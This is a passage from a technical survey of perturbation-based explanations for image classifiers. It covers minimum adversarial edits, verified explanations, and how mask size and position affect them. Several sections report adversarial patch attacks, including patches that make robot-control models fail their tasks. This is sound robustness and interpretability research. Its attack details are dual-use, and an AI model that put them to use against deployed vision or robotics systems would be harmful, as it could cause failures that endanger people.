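Region A in the linear example matters because it is black. Light there would lower the score, so the decision depends on its absence. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) call a feature that must be absent a pertinent negative, a term from medicine. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of phlegm and chills points to flu. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives.

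The method searches for pertinent negatives and pertinent positives separately. For pertinent negatives, it looks for the smallest addition to the picture that changes the class. For a handwritten 3, it found that adding a short horizontal line at the top would turn the digit into a 5. For pertinent positives, it looks for the smallest part of the existing strokes that is enough by itself to keep the class. Both searches can include a penalty for pictures that an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic digits, reproduces poorly. This makes it harder for the search to succeed with meaningless noise.

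Robustness-S can reflect both the strokes that are present and those that are absent, because an edit may brighten or darken any pixel in the region. Hsieh and colleagues found that their method highlights parts of the black background as well as the strokes. In a picture of a 7, for example, it marked black areas where white pixels would make the digit look like a 4 or a 0. Attribution methods that multiply by the pixel's value miss these areas when black is stored as zero. Rescaling the pixel values so that black is non-zero can make the areas appear, even though the picture itself hasn't changed.

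Absence is harder to define in photographs. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as "no signal". *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that black pixels in a natural image can carry meaning, so changing them both removes black and adds something new, and the two effects can't be separated. The paper instead defines absence in terms of concepts, so that a unit in a network encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the picture lowers the unit's activation. For example, a network might recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of snouts typical of other breeds.

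An ordinary attribution map of the setter cannot show this, because the other snouts are not in the picture. So Hesse and colleagues compute attributions for "Irish setter" on pictures of other classes and look for negative values. They note that this resembles a targeted adversarial attack, which also uses the gradient for a class other than the predicted one.

When a small edit to an empty part of a photograph is enough to flip the decision, the network may be responding to a recognisable feature that the edit adds, such as a spaniel's snout, or to a pattern that means nothing to a person. The size of the edit does not show which explanation is correct, and in ordinary networks the second is always possible.

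### Why this class and not that one

The targeted form of Robustness-S replaces the condition f(x + δ) ≠ y with f(x + δ) = t, where t is a chosen class. This identifies the pixels that separate one particular class from another. For an image of a 7 with target 9, Hsieh and colleagues' method highlighted the upper left of the digit, where extra white would close the loop of a 9. With target 2, it highlighted the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would complete a 2.

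The untargeted value is the smallest of the targeted values over all other classes, and the nearest class can differ from region to region. Suppose "dog" scores 9, "wolf" 8 and "cat" 7, and the scores are linear. In a patch of grass, the weights for "dog" and "wolf" differ by a vector of length 2, and those for "dog" and "cat" by one of length 10. The smallest edit to the patch that ties "dog" with "wolf" has length 1/2 = 0.5, and the smallest that ties "dog" with "cat" has length 2/10 = 0.2. The smallest edit that flips the label therefore changes it to "cat", although "wolf" has the second-highest score.

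Targeting also matters when some errors are worse than others. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2026) gives the example of a stop sign whose nearest rival class is "no passing", while the dangerous confusion is with "60 kph". Its system, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the balance between the two chosen classes. It then finds the longest run of top-ranked pixels for which it can prove that no change of up to ε per pixel makes "60 kph" score as high as "stop". Adding pixels can only make a flip easier, so ViTaX can use binary search and needs few proofs. The guarantee covers only the two chosen classes, so a third class could still score higher than "stop".

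### Greedy and Greedy-AS

Hsieh and colleagues also used the measure to construct explanations. They look for a set of at most K pixels that either has the smallest possible Robustness-S or gives the remaining pixels the largest possible Robustness-S. There are too many sets to try them all, so they build one up in steps.

The simple method, Greedy, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the pixel that most improves the objective. This fails when pixels matter only in combination. Suppose the smallest flipping edit has length 1, and an attacker can make it by changing either of two pixels. Holding both fixed raises the smallest edit to 3, but holding only one fixed has no effect because the attacker can use the other. Greedy therefore gives each of the two pixels a gain of zero, the same as an irrelevant pixel.

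Greedy-AS, short for greedy by aggregation score, measures each pixel's gain in the company of others. It draws random subsets of the pixels not yet chosen, adds each subset S to the chosen set and runs an attack to find the resulting value v. It then fits a linear formula to the results by minimising

Σ (w·b(S) + c − v(S))²,

where b(S) is a list of ones and zeros that records which pixels are in the subset. The fitted weight for each pixel is its aggregation score.

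If the sum runs over every possible subset, the weight equals the pixel's Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from game theory. A voter's Banzhaf value is the average difference the voter makes by joining a coalition, with every coalition of the other voters equally likely. In the example, v is 1 with neither pixel held fixed, 1 with only one fixed and 3 with both fixed. Each pixel adds 0 when it joins alone and 2 when it joins the other, so its Banzhaf value is 1, while an irrelevant pixel's would be 0.

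Hsieh and colleagues sampled 5,000 subsets for each regression and added the best 5% of pixels at every step. That sample size is reasonable for a digit of 784 pixels. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves that a related regression needs on the order of n log n evaluations for n features to keep the error within a set bound. Here n log n is about 5,200, though such results leave out a constant factor.

Both parts of Greedy-AS improved its results on MNIST. For edits to the relevant pixels, where lower is better, plain Greedy scored 172, a single regression without the step-by-step selection scored 84, and Greedy-AS scored 83. For edits to the remaining pixels, where higher is better, the single regression scored 86 and Greedy-AS scored 98. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that repeating the regression puts more weight on combinations with the most important pixels.

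### Results on digits, photographs and text

The experiments covered three classifiers: a convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet for ImageNet, and a network that sorts questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. Each result is an average over 100 random examples. For images, the relevant set grew from 5% to 45% of the pixels, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. For text, the edits changed the lists of numbers that represent either the five highest-ranked words or all the others. Each measurement used 100-step projected gradient attacks and a binary search for the smallest successful budget.

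| Ranking | MNIST, relevant | MNIST, rest | ImageNet, relevant | ImageNet, rest | Yahoo, relevant | Yahoo, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 | 2.41 | 2.13 |
| Plain gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 | 2.91 | 1.97 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 | 3.34 | 1.81 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | 176.61 | 78.58 | 158.01 | 21.56 | – | – |
| Random | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 | 7.64 | 1.71 |

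The "Relevant" columns show the result of editing only the highest-ranked features (lower is better), and the "Rest" columns show the result of editing everything else (higher is better).

Greedy-AS has the best score in every column, but it selects pixels by the same measure that the table reports, as Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge. Plain gradients do surprisingly well. On ImageNet, the difference between 43.97 and 45.53 was not statistically significant, although the difference between 31.62 and 27.13 was. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that gradients do well because they need no reference picture. The linear formula gives another reason. Among sets of K pixels, the one with the largest weights has the smallest M/‖w_S‖₂. To the extent that a network is linear near the picture, ranking pixels by the size of their gradient entries finds this set.

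The ImageNet scores for random pixels are a reason for caution about the measure. For edits to the relevant pixels, where a lower score is better, a random set scores more than twice as high as the Greedy-AS set on MNIST. On ImageNet it scores only 28% higher than Greedy-AS, and lower than SHAP. Editing randomly scattered pixels in a photograph is apparently almost as effective as editing a carefully chosen set.

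Fong and Vedaldi's masks scored 158 on the same measurement, far worse than random pixels. They designed their masks to be smooth and to avoid adversarial effects, so the masks may select compact areas where the network is less sensitive. If so, values for scattered pixels don't reliably predict the values for a solid region of the same area.

To check their results with measures other than their own, Hsieh and colleagues ran the Deletion test with random fills and the Insertion test, which starts from the fill and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. On ImageNet, Greedy-AS had the best Insertion score, 184, against 151 for the runner-up, but SHAP had the better (lower) Deletion score, 143 against 220. They suspect that SHAP's score comes from adversarial artefacts, meaning pixels that are easy to exploit but have no visible meaning. The same suspicion applies to Greedy-AS, which selects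 pixels because they are easy to exploit. They reply that the pixels it highlights look meaningful, such as the face of a Maltese dog, but a person's sense of what looks right is weak evidence about a network.

Greedy-AS's results also depend on the choice of fill. With a black fill, Greedy-AS ranked sixth of nine in the MNIST Deletion test. Many of the pixels it selects are black background, which a black fill does not change.

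Greedy-AS's explanations are also unstable. Hsieh and colleagues searched within a distance of 0.1 of each MNIST image for an altered version whose top 20% of pixels overlapped least with the original selection. On average, 61% of the selection changed for Greedy-AS, compared with 45% for plain gradients and 85% for a random ranking. The researchers attribute this instability to the network's own sensitivity and expect a network more resistant to attacks to give more stable explanations.

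### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

All of these figures come from attacks. An attack that finds a flipping edit of length 0.3 proves that the minimum is at most 0.3, but a smaller edit may exist. Formal verification can provide a lower bound. It calculates limits on the class scores over every permitted edit up to a chosen length. If those limits show that the original class always scores highest, no edit within that length can flip the decision. A proof for length 0.1 therefore shows that the minimum is above 0.1.

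Comparing regions requires both an upper and a lower bound on the smallest edit that flips the decision. Suppose an attack finds edits of length 0.3 in the grass and 0.5 in the dog's head. The grass may not be easier to exploit, because the search could have missed an edit of length 0.2 in the head. To prove that it is easier, one would have to show that no edit to the head of length 0.3 or less flips the decision.

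In the linear example, such a proof takes one line. If each pixel in region A can move by at most 0.05, the score falls by at most 3×0.05 + 4×0.05 = 0.35, which leaves it at 0.15 or more. For a network, a verifier carries a similar calculation through every layer, and the limits it computes can become much too wide. Suppose two units always hold the same value, between 0 and 1, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a calculation that treats them separately allows anything from −1 to 1. These limits are still correct, so a proof based on them is valid, but they are too loose to prove many true statements. More precise verifiers split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

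Hsieh and colleagues used attacks because verification was too slow and its bounds were often loose. Fel and colleagues chose verification for an explanation method called EVA, objecting that attack-based explanations sometimes need more than 50,000 attacks for one picture and that failed attacks prove nothing. EVA calculates an upper limit on how far any rival class could get ahead when every pixel can change by a small amount. It repeats the calculation with one region held fixed, and the drop in the limit is the region's score. If either limit is zero or below, no edit it covers can flip the decision. The score has no such guarantee, because the difference between two upper limits can be larger or smaller than the true difference.

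Attack and verification results also have to use the same norm. Verifiers usually limit the L∞ norm, while Hsieh and colleagues measured L2. An edit's L2 length is at least its largest single change, so an L∞ proof for ε also rules out every L2 edit up to ε. But in a region with n pixel values, the smallest L2 edit that flips the decision can be up to √n times as long as the smallest L∞ edit, so ε may be far below the true L2 minimum.

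### Verified explanations and their present scale

In *VeriX* (2022), Wu, Wu and Barrett define a verified explanation as a set of pixels that provably guarantees the decision within a budget ε. While these pixels keep their values, no change of up to ε to the other pixels can alter the class, so the Robustness-S of everything outside the set is greater than ε. Researchers who use logic-based methods call such a set an abductive explanation.

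VeriX builds the set by going through the pixels one at a time, from least to most sensitive, while keeping a group of pixels that may vary. For each new pixel, a verifier checks whether changing that pixel and the group together by up to ε can flip the class. If not, the pixel joins the group. If so, the pixel becomes part of the explanation, and the verifier returns an edited image that shows the flip.

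A pixel's place in the explanation therefore depends on which pixels VeriX has already freed. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) stress in *FAME* that two pixels can each be irrelevant alone but critical together. In their worked example, one decision has two valid explanations, because fixing x₁ guarantees the class and so does fixing x₂ and x₃ together. Both sets are minimal, since neither guarantees the class if a feature is removed, but only x₁ alone is the minimum, the smallest set possible. Such a guarantee proves that a set is sufficient, but not that the network relied on that set rather than the other.

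The explanation also changes with ε. For one handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues found that changing the pixels by up to 1% could not alter the class, so the explanation was empty. Larger values of ε produced larger explanations, and the shape of the 0 became visible in them. Like the regions found by Hsieh and colleagues, VeriX explanations often include black background. For a 2, the explanation contained pixels on the left and in the middle that have to stay dark to rule out a 0 or a 3.

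With budgets of 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs, the average explanation for a digit had 181 of its 784 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute, while the average for a traffic sign had 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. Processing the pixels in random order increased the average digit explanation to 294 pixels. A less precise verifier took only 106 seconds, but its explanations averaged 331 pixels because every pixel it could not verify had to stay in the set.

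Much of the method's running time goes to checking pixels one at a time, so it slows down as images get larger, as *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) notes. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which tests batches of pixels by binary search. Boumazouza and colleagues free batches of pixels at once, using bounds that add up each pixel's worst possible effect. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, their method took 7.4 seconds and left 322 pixels in the explanation, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds and left 338. They also produced the first such explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, using a small ResNet from a verification contest.

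The largest network that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* had 230,000 non-linear units and was trained to resist attacks. They gave the verifier 60 seconds to check each pixel and recorded undecided pixels as "unknown". For three handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, the explanations averaged 457 pixels, more than half the picture. The verifier found a flip for 207 of these and left 249 undecided. Each picture took about 74 minutes. Under the older definition, which keeps undecided pixels fixed, each picture took four hours and the verifier found no flips.

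This is still far from feasible for photographs at ImageNet size. A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so checking each one separately, with every check running to a 60-second limit, would take about 35 days for a single explanation. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) confirms that verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, and notes that finding the smallest possible explanation belongs to a class of problems thought to be even harder than verification.

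Checking one fixed mask is easier than VeriX's task, because there is no set of pixels to search for. Each budget needs only one check, and a few checks at different budgets give a lower bound on the minimum edit size. Small masks also help, because the limits that fast verifiers calculate are tighter when fewer pixels can change. It is therefore realistic to report both upper and lower bounds for each region on a digit or traffic-sign network. On a large ImageNet classifier, the attack's upper bound is usually the only one available, and a table of regions should list it as "at most 0.3" rather than "0.3".

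## How the size of the mask changes the result

Adding pixels to a mask either shrinks the smallest edit that flips the decision or leaves its size unchanged. A large region can therefore look more sensitive than a small one even if its pixels have no more influence on the decision. Some experiments have nevertheless found larger edits in larger masks, a sign that the search missed the smallest ones.

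### The nesting rule

Suppose mask B contains every pixel of mask A, and let r(A) and r(B) be the lengths of the smallest edits that flip the decision in each. Any edit confined to A is also a permitted edit in B, because it simply leaves B's other pixels alone. It produces the same picture and has the same length, so the smallest edit in B can't be longer than the smallest edit in A:

r(B) ≤ r(A).

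The proof holds for any network, every norm, and both targeted and untargeted edits. It also holds for patch replacement, since the new content can include the original values of the extra pixels. If no edit in A flips the decision, r(A) is infinite and the rule is trivially true.

Huang and Marques-Silva state the same rule for edits within a given distance: if changing a set of inputs can change the class, so can changing any larger set that contains it. Their method for building an explanation frees inputs one at a time, as VeriX does. Because later steps only free more inputs, the rule means that an input that had to stay fixed never needs a second check.

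Enlarging an occlusion mask can undo a change in the model's decision, because every masked pixel takes a fixed fill value. Suppose the margin is 0.5, one pixel contributes 0.8 to it and its neighbour contributes −0.6. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the margin to −0.3 and flips the decision. Blacking out both raises it to 0.3 and restores the original label.

The rule applies to true minimum edits, but an attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured how tight these bounds are for edits to whole images. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, and compared each result with the smallest edit any attack had found. An attack that always matched the smallest edit would score 100%. On CIFAR-10, the best attack scored 92.9% for L2 and 97.6% for L∞, while several implementations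 scored below 40%. One version of the Brendel and Bethge attack found an L2 edit of any size for only 38% of images.

If mask B contains mask A and a search finds a longer edit in B than in A, it has missed a shorter edit in B. The simplest fix is to start the search in B from the edit found in A.

### How quickly the minimum falls

The linear formula from the last section shows how much difference area can make. If a mask contains n pixels that all have weight w, the smallest L2 edit spreads the change evenly and has length M/(w√n), where M is the margin. Each pixel moves by M/(wn). With a margin of 2 and a weight of 0.05, the results are:

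| Pixels in the mask | Smallest L2 edit | Change to each pixel | Total change (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.1 | 40 |

Suppose a dog covers 400 pixels, a patch of grass covers 100, and every pixel has the same influence on the network's decision. The dog then needs an L2 edit only half as long as the grass does, because its mask is larger. Minimum edits of 2 for the dog and 4 for the grass are therefore not evidence that the network is more sensitive to the dog's pixels, and raw scores for regions of different areas are not comparable.

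Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, proved a general version of the formula. For a linear classifier, the smallest edit in the Lp norm is

M / ‖w_S‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

If the mask is a random fraction a of the pixel values, ‖w_S‖_q is about a^(1/q) times its value for the whole picture. The smallest L2 edit therefore grows as 1/√a and the smallest L∞ edit as 1/a. If the mask covers a random 1% of the pixel values, the smallest L2 edit is about 10 times as large as for the whole picture, and the smallest L∞ edit is about 100 times as large.

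Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 with 10,000 ImageNet pictures, and on smaller networks for digits and CIFAR-10. For each picture they drew a random set of pixel values and ran a gradient attack that changed only those values. At a given budget, the success rate depended heavily on the size of the set. When they multiplied each budget by a for L∞, or by √a for L2, the success curves for sets of different sizes nearly coincided.

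The fit was worse for L1, perhaps because the smallest L1 edit in the formula depends only on the largest weight in the mask. A few weights in a real network may be much larger than the rest, and a larger random mask is more likely to include one of them.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already proved the L2 result for non-linear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. They restricted edits to a random set of directions, each mixing all the pixels. With one direction for every 100 pixel values, the formula predicts edits 10 times as long as unrestricted ones. On average they were 10.4 times as long for VGG-19 on ImageNet and 11 times for a small CIFAR-10 network. A solid region need not follow the same curve, because its pixels may be more or less influential than average.

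### Why larger squares needed longer edits in one experiment

Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces L_p Norms of Adversarial Examples*, compared masks of different sizes and positions on ImageNet, using the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The masks covered about 17%, 28% or 45% of the picture, and were a square in the centre, a frame around the edge or pixels scattered at random. The attack was meant to make the network predict a chosen class. At each of its 250 steps, it moved every pixel value in the mask by 0.004, about 1/255, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. The only limit on the total change was the valid range of pixel values.

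The researchers tested whether an edit computed on one network also fools another, which is called transfer. For each pair of networks, they collected 2,000 whole-image edits that transferred, then attacked the same pictures again with each of the nine masks. On average, 76% of the confined edits also transferred. This table gives their mean L2 length for three of the six pairs. The first network in each pair is the one used to compute the edit.

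| Mask | AlexNet to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to AlexNet | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 7.35 | 6.91 | 3.76 |
| Centre, 17% | 6.55 | 4.01 | 2.79 |
| Centre, 28% | 6.47 | 5.01 | 3.70 |
| Centre, 45% | 6.80 | 6.71 | 4.65 |
| Frame, 17% | 9.86 | 6.07 | 4.32 |
| Frame, 28% | 8.92 | 6.71 | 4.85 |
| Frame, 45% | 8.44 | 7.79 | 5.78 |
| Scattered, 17% | 8.11 | 5.20 | 3.81 |
| Scattered, 28% | 6.82 | 5.97 | 4.35 |
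| Scattered, 45% | 7.42 | 7.21 | 5.04 |

At equal area, the edits needed were shortest in the centre for all six pairs and all three sizes. They were shorter for scattered pixels than for the frame in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

The effect of size is harder to explain. For every pair, edits were longer in the largest centre square than in the smallest, even though the largest square contains the smallest and so its shortest possible edit can't be longer. Ozbulak and colleagues report the opposite trend for frames and scattered pixels, but their figures show it only for edits computed on AlexNet. With the other two networks, edits were longer at 45% than at 17% for every kind of mask.

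One likely cause is that the attack moves influential and uninfluential pixels by the same amount, so it does not minimise the edit's L2 length. On a linear classifier with margin M and weights w on the n pixels in the mask, such an edit has length M√n/‖w‖₁, while the minimum is M/‖w‖₂. Suppose the margin is 2 and the mask holds 100 pixels of weight 0.05. Both lengths are then 4. Adding 300 pixels of weight 0.005 lowers the minimum slightly, to 3.94, but raises the length of the attack's edit to 6.15, because most of the change now goes to pixels that hardly matter. Growing a centre square beyond the main object could have the same effect. Larger masks also make each step longer, with an L2 length of 0.62 in the smallest centre square and 1.04 in the largest.

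The averages also include only the edits that transferred, so the averages for different masks may cover different pictures. Suppose an edit of length 3 in a small mask fools both networks on an easy picture, but no edit in that mask transfers for a hard one. With a larger mask, the easy picture might need an edit of length 2.5 and the hard one an edit of length 7. The mean would rise from 3 to 4.75, even though the larger mask made neither picture harder to edit.

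Selection can't be the whole explanation, because in 43% of cases the confined edit had a smaller L∞ size than the whole-image edit for the same picture. The confined edit was also a permitted whole-image edit, so in those cases the whole-image search had missed a smaller one. The paper's title is therefore accurate for the edits this attack finds, but confining an edit can never reduce the true minimum size.

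### What a smaller mask costs in success and computation

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, confined three standard attacks to the centre of the picture:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps within a fixed budget.
- C&W, Carlini and Wagner's attack, has no fixed budget but penalises long edits.

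The experiment used 50 ImageNet pictures from nine classes and one network, InceptionV3. PGD and C&W counted as successful if they changed the network's decision within 250 iterations. FGSM only had to halve the network's confidence in the original class, so its success rate can include pictures for which the decision stayed the same.

The paper describes its mask settings of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 as fractions of the pixels, but they appear to be fractions of the picture's side length. FGSM changes every pixel in the mask by the same amount, so its average change over the whole picture should be proportional to the mask's area. The average fell by 43%, 74% and 94%, which matches masks covering about 56%, 25% and 6% of the picture. The table uses these areas.

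| Area of the mask | FGSM success | PGD success | C&W success | Extra iterations, PGD | Extra iterations, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 100% | 82% | – | – |
| 56% | 72% | 100% | 88% | 66% | 6% |
| 25% | 60% | 84% | 82% | 392% | 33% |
| 6% | 22% | 36% | 72% | 2,258% | 589% |

With the smallest mask, PGD needed about 24 times as many iterations as on the whole picture and still failed on almost two thirds of the pictures. It could change each pixel by at most 0.02, so it could not make up for the smaller area with stronger changes. C&W could, which probably explains much of its higher success rate. The limit of 250 iterations may also have caused some of the failures.

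C&W changed the model's decision on 44 of the 50 pictures with the 56% mask, but on only 41 with no mask. Any edit allowed with the mask is also allowed without it, so the whole-image search must have missed edits that work. PGD confirms this, since it changed the decision on all 50 pictures with no mask.

The attacks partly compensated for the smaller area by changing each pixel more. With the 6% mask, PGD changed each permitted pixel about five times as much on average as in a whole-image edit, and C&W about six times as much. The linear formula with equal weights would predict 16 times. Pixels near the centre may be more influential than average, although in whole-image edits these attacks also make some changes to pixels that matter little.

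The step size may also need adjusting. Godfrey and colleagues found that with some standard step sizes, their edits never reached the permitted budget. Under their rule for L∞ searches, the step for a mask with 1% of the pixel values is about a third larger than the step for the whole picture. Using one step size for every mask could make some regions look harder to edit than they are.

### Allowing for area when comparing regions

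The simplest way to control for mask size is to give every region the same area, as Ozbulak and colleagues did. This works well for squares on a grid but less well for objects, because a mask that fits a dog's head in one photograph may cover the whole dog and part of the lawn in another.

The experimenter can also start with a small mask inside each region, add pixels in a fixed order, and plot the smallest edit found against mask size, for example at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the picture. Each mask contains the previous one, so the true minimum can never rise, and a rise in the measured curve means the search missed a smaller edit. If the dog's curve is below the grass's at every size, the dog is easier to edit at equal area. If the curves cross, which region is easier to edit depends on the mask size.

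Hsieh and colleagues used the area under such a curve as their score. The area is convenient for ranking attribution maps, but it doesn't show where two curves cross. Small masks also have a large influence on it. With equal weights, the L2 minimum at 5% of the picture is three times the minimum at 45%. If no edit within the smallest mask flips the decision, the area is infinite unless the experimenter sets a cap, and the result then depends on that cap.

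The curve also depends on the order in which pixels are added to the mask. Fel and colleagues point out that the best set of k pixels can change drastically as k changes. For example, an edit of length 3 to pixel A alone might flip the decision, while pixels B and C flip it only when edited together, with an edit of length 1. The best single pixel is then A, but the best pair is B and C, so no single ordering is best at both sizes.

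A score relative to random masks of equal area works for regions of any shape. Suppose a region covers a fraction a of the picture and holds a fraction g of the gradient's squared length. In a linear classifier, its smallest L2 edit is about √(a/g) times as long as the edit a random mask of that area needs. A region with 10% of the area and 40% of the squared length therefore needs an edit half as long. The margin cancels out of this ratio, so the ratio is easier to average over pictures that the network classifies with different confidence.

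For a solid region, the random masks should also be solid. Scattered pixels needed smaller edits than the frame in almost all of Ozbulak and colleagues' comparisons, so they are a poor baseline for a compact shape. A better baseline comes from moving the region's outline to about 20 random positions, finding an edit at each, and ranking the original region's edit among them by size. This takes about 21 times as much computation as a single search. The ratio or rank should appear beside the raw edit size, because a region can be unusually sensitive for its area and still need a highly visible edit.

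### Masks that are too small or too large

A very small mask may fail because it has too few pixels. In the linear example with a margin of 2 and weights of 0.05, moving a pixel across its full range changes the margin by 0.05, so no mask with fewer than 40 pixels can flip the decision. If the pixels start at mid-grey, they can move only half as far, and the minimum rises to 80. Below these sizes every region fails, even if some regions have more influence than others. The lowest margin reached in each region can still show a difference between them.

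With a very large mask, almost every search succeeds, so two regions can have nearly the same success rate even if one needs much fainter edits than the other. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, trained a network to generate patches and placed each one where an attribution map had its highest value. Against a ResNet on ImageNet, success rose from 19% for patches of 8 by 8 pixels to 80% at 16 by 16 and 98% at 32 by 32. At 64 by 64, about 8% of the picture, it was almost 100%. The useful range of mask sizes also depends on position. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) found that even 10 by 10 patches changed the label of about 70% of pictures when each patch could go in its best place.

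Once flip rates have reached 100%, minimum edit sizes can still distinguish large regions, but the differences shrink as the regions grow. The minimum L2 edit for a random half of the picture is only about 1.4 times as long as for the whole picture. Large masks are also likely to include both the object and its background, in which case a successful edit gives little indication of which mattered.

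Flip rates are most useful at mask sizes where only some pictures flip, but they can also be least stable there. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested patches on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Attack success was modest for patches of up to 1% of the image, then reached 77% at 2% and 99% at 5%. Results across three random seeds varied most at 2% to 3% and were identical once success reached 100%. Comparing regions at these intermediate sizes therefore requires several runs for each region.

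## How the position of the mask changes the result

Two masks of equal area can give very different results in different parts of the image. A position sweep measures this difference by moving a patch across the image in small steps and recording the model's output at each one. The experimenter can paste the same patch at every position or search for new patch content at each, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about where the model is vulnerable.

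### Running a position sweep

The experimenter first chooses the patch width s and the stride t, which is the number of pixels between neighbouring positions. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a square patch has

((224 − s)/t + 1)²

positions, provided that t divides 224 − s exactly. If it doesn't, the sweep misses a strip along two edges. A patch 50 pixels wide with a stride of 2 has 88 positions per side, or 7,744 in total.

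The map can show the flip rate at each position across many pictures, or how far the score falls at each position for a single picture. When the network is very confident, the margin is a better measure of this drop than the probability. If "dog" leads its only serious rival by 12 and the patch cuts the lead to 8, the probability of "dog" falls only from 0.999994 to 0.9997, which would be too small a change to see on a map.

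The map is also blurrier than the stride suggests. At a stride of 2 pixels, neighbouring 50-pixel patches share 96% of their area, and each pixel far enough from the image's edge lies inside 625 patches. A bright area 50 pixels wide may therefore come from a much smaller feature.

### Pasting one patch or searching afresh

Testing a ready-made patch takes one forward pass per position, while optimising a new patch for each position takes hundreds of forward and backward passes. For example, *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) needed an average of 379 iterations per image to optimise a patch against a large transformer. The table uses that figure to compare the two methods when sweeping a 50-pixel patch across an image.

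| Stride | Positions | Pasting (forward passes) | Fresh search (forward and backward passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,744 | 7,744 | 2.9 million |
| 6 | 900 | 900 | 341,000 |
| 29 | 49 | 49 | 18,600 |

Dutta and Zhang's attack took about 19 seconds per picture on a fast graphics processor. At that speed, searching afresh at 49 positions would take about 16 minutes, and at 7,744 positions about 41 hours. These are overestimates, because part of the 19 seconds was spent choosing the position. Restarts would multiply these times. A practical compromise is to search afresh on a coarse grid and use a finer stride only around the most sensitive positions. The moving patch of Rao and colleagues takes even less computation, but it finds one effective position and does not map the others.

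An experiment on robot control shows how much the results of the two methods can differ. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked FastWAM, a model that controls a robot from camera images, with a patch covering about 6.5% of the input. They placed patches in each corner of the main camera's view and ran 2,000 simulated trials for each condition. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot completed its task, which was 97.65% without a patch.

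| Content of the patch | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.45 | 97.55 | 96.20 | 93.80 |
| Optimised for that corner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimised for the upper left | 0 | 93.50 | 94.85 | 95.00 |

Running a new search in each corner shows that the model is vulnerable in all four. The patch found for the upper-left corner had about as much effect as random content in the other three, so pasting it in every corner would wrongly suggest that the model is vulnerable in only one. Some edits fail when shifted by even one pixel.

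Pasting a pattern therefore shows where that pattern works. To find out whether any pattern in a region could change the decision, the experimenter has to run a new search there.

### The PatchMap sweep

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* introduced PatchMap in August 2025, a dataset built from a much larger sweep with ready-made patches. The researchers pasted ten patches onto ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and classified the results with an ordinary ResNet-50. They used patches 50, 25 and 10 pixels wide, moved them in steps of two pixels, and recorded the predicted class and confidence for each placement.

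Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made the patches for *ImageNet-Patch*. They optimised each patch to produce one class, such as "plate" or "electric guitar", on three other networks: AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. During the optimisation they rotated the patch at random and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre along each axis, so that it would work at many positions. These shifts kept the patch away from the edges of the image. About 40% of the positions in a full 50-pixel sweep are closer to an edge than any position used in the optimisation, so a weak effect there may be due more to the patch than to the classifier.

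The paper reports results at the best position for two of the ten patches. A picture counts as flipped if the patch changes the model's label for it at any position. The last two columns give the largest fall in the probability of the correct class at any position, averaged over the pictures.

| Patch width | Flipped by "Plate" | Flipped by "Guitar" | Largest fall, "Plate" | Largest fall, "Guitar" |
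|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 84% | 94% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 25 pixels | 79% | 82% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10 pixels | 69% | 71% | 0.45 | 0.48 |

A 10 by 10 patch covers 0.2% of the picture, not the roughly 2% reported in the paper, so these flip rates are even more surprising.

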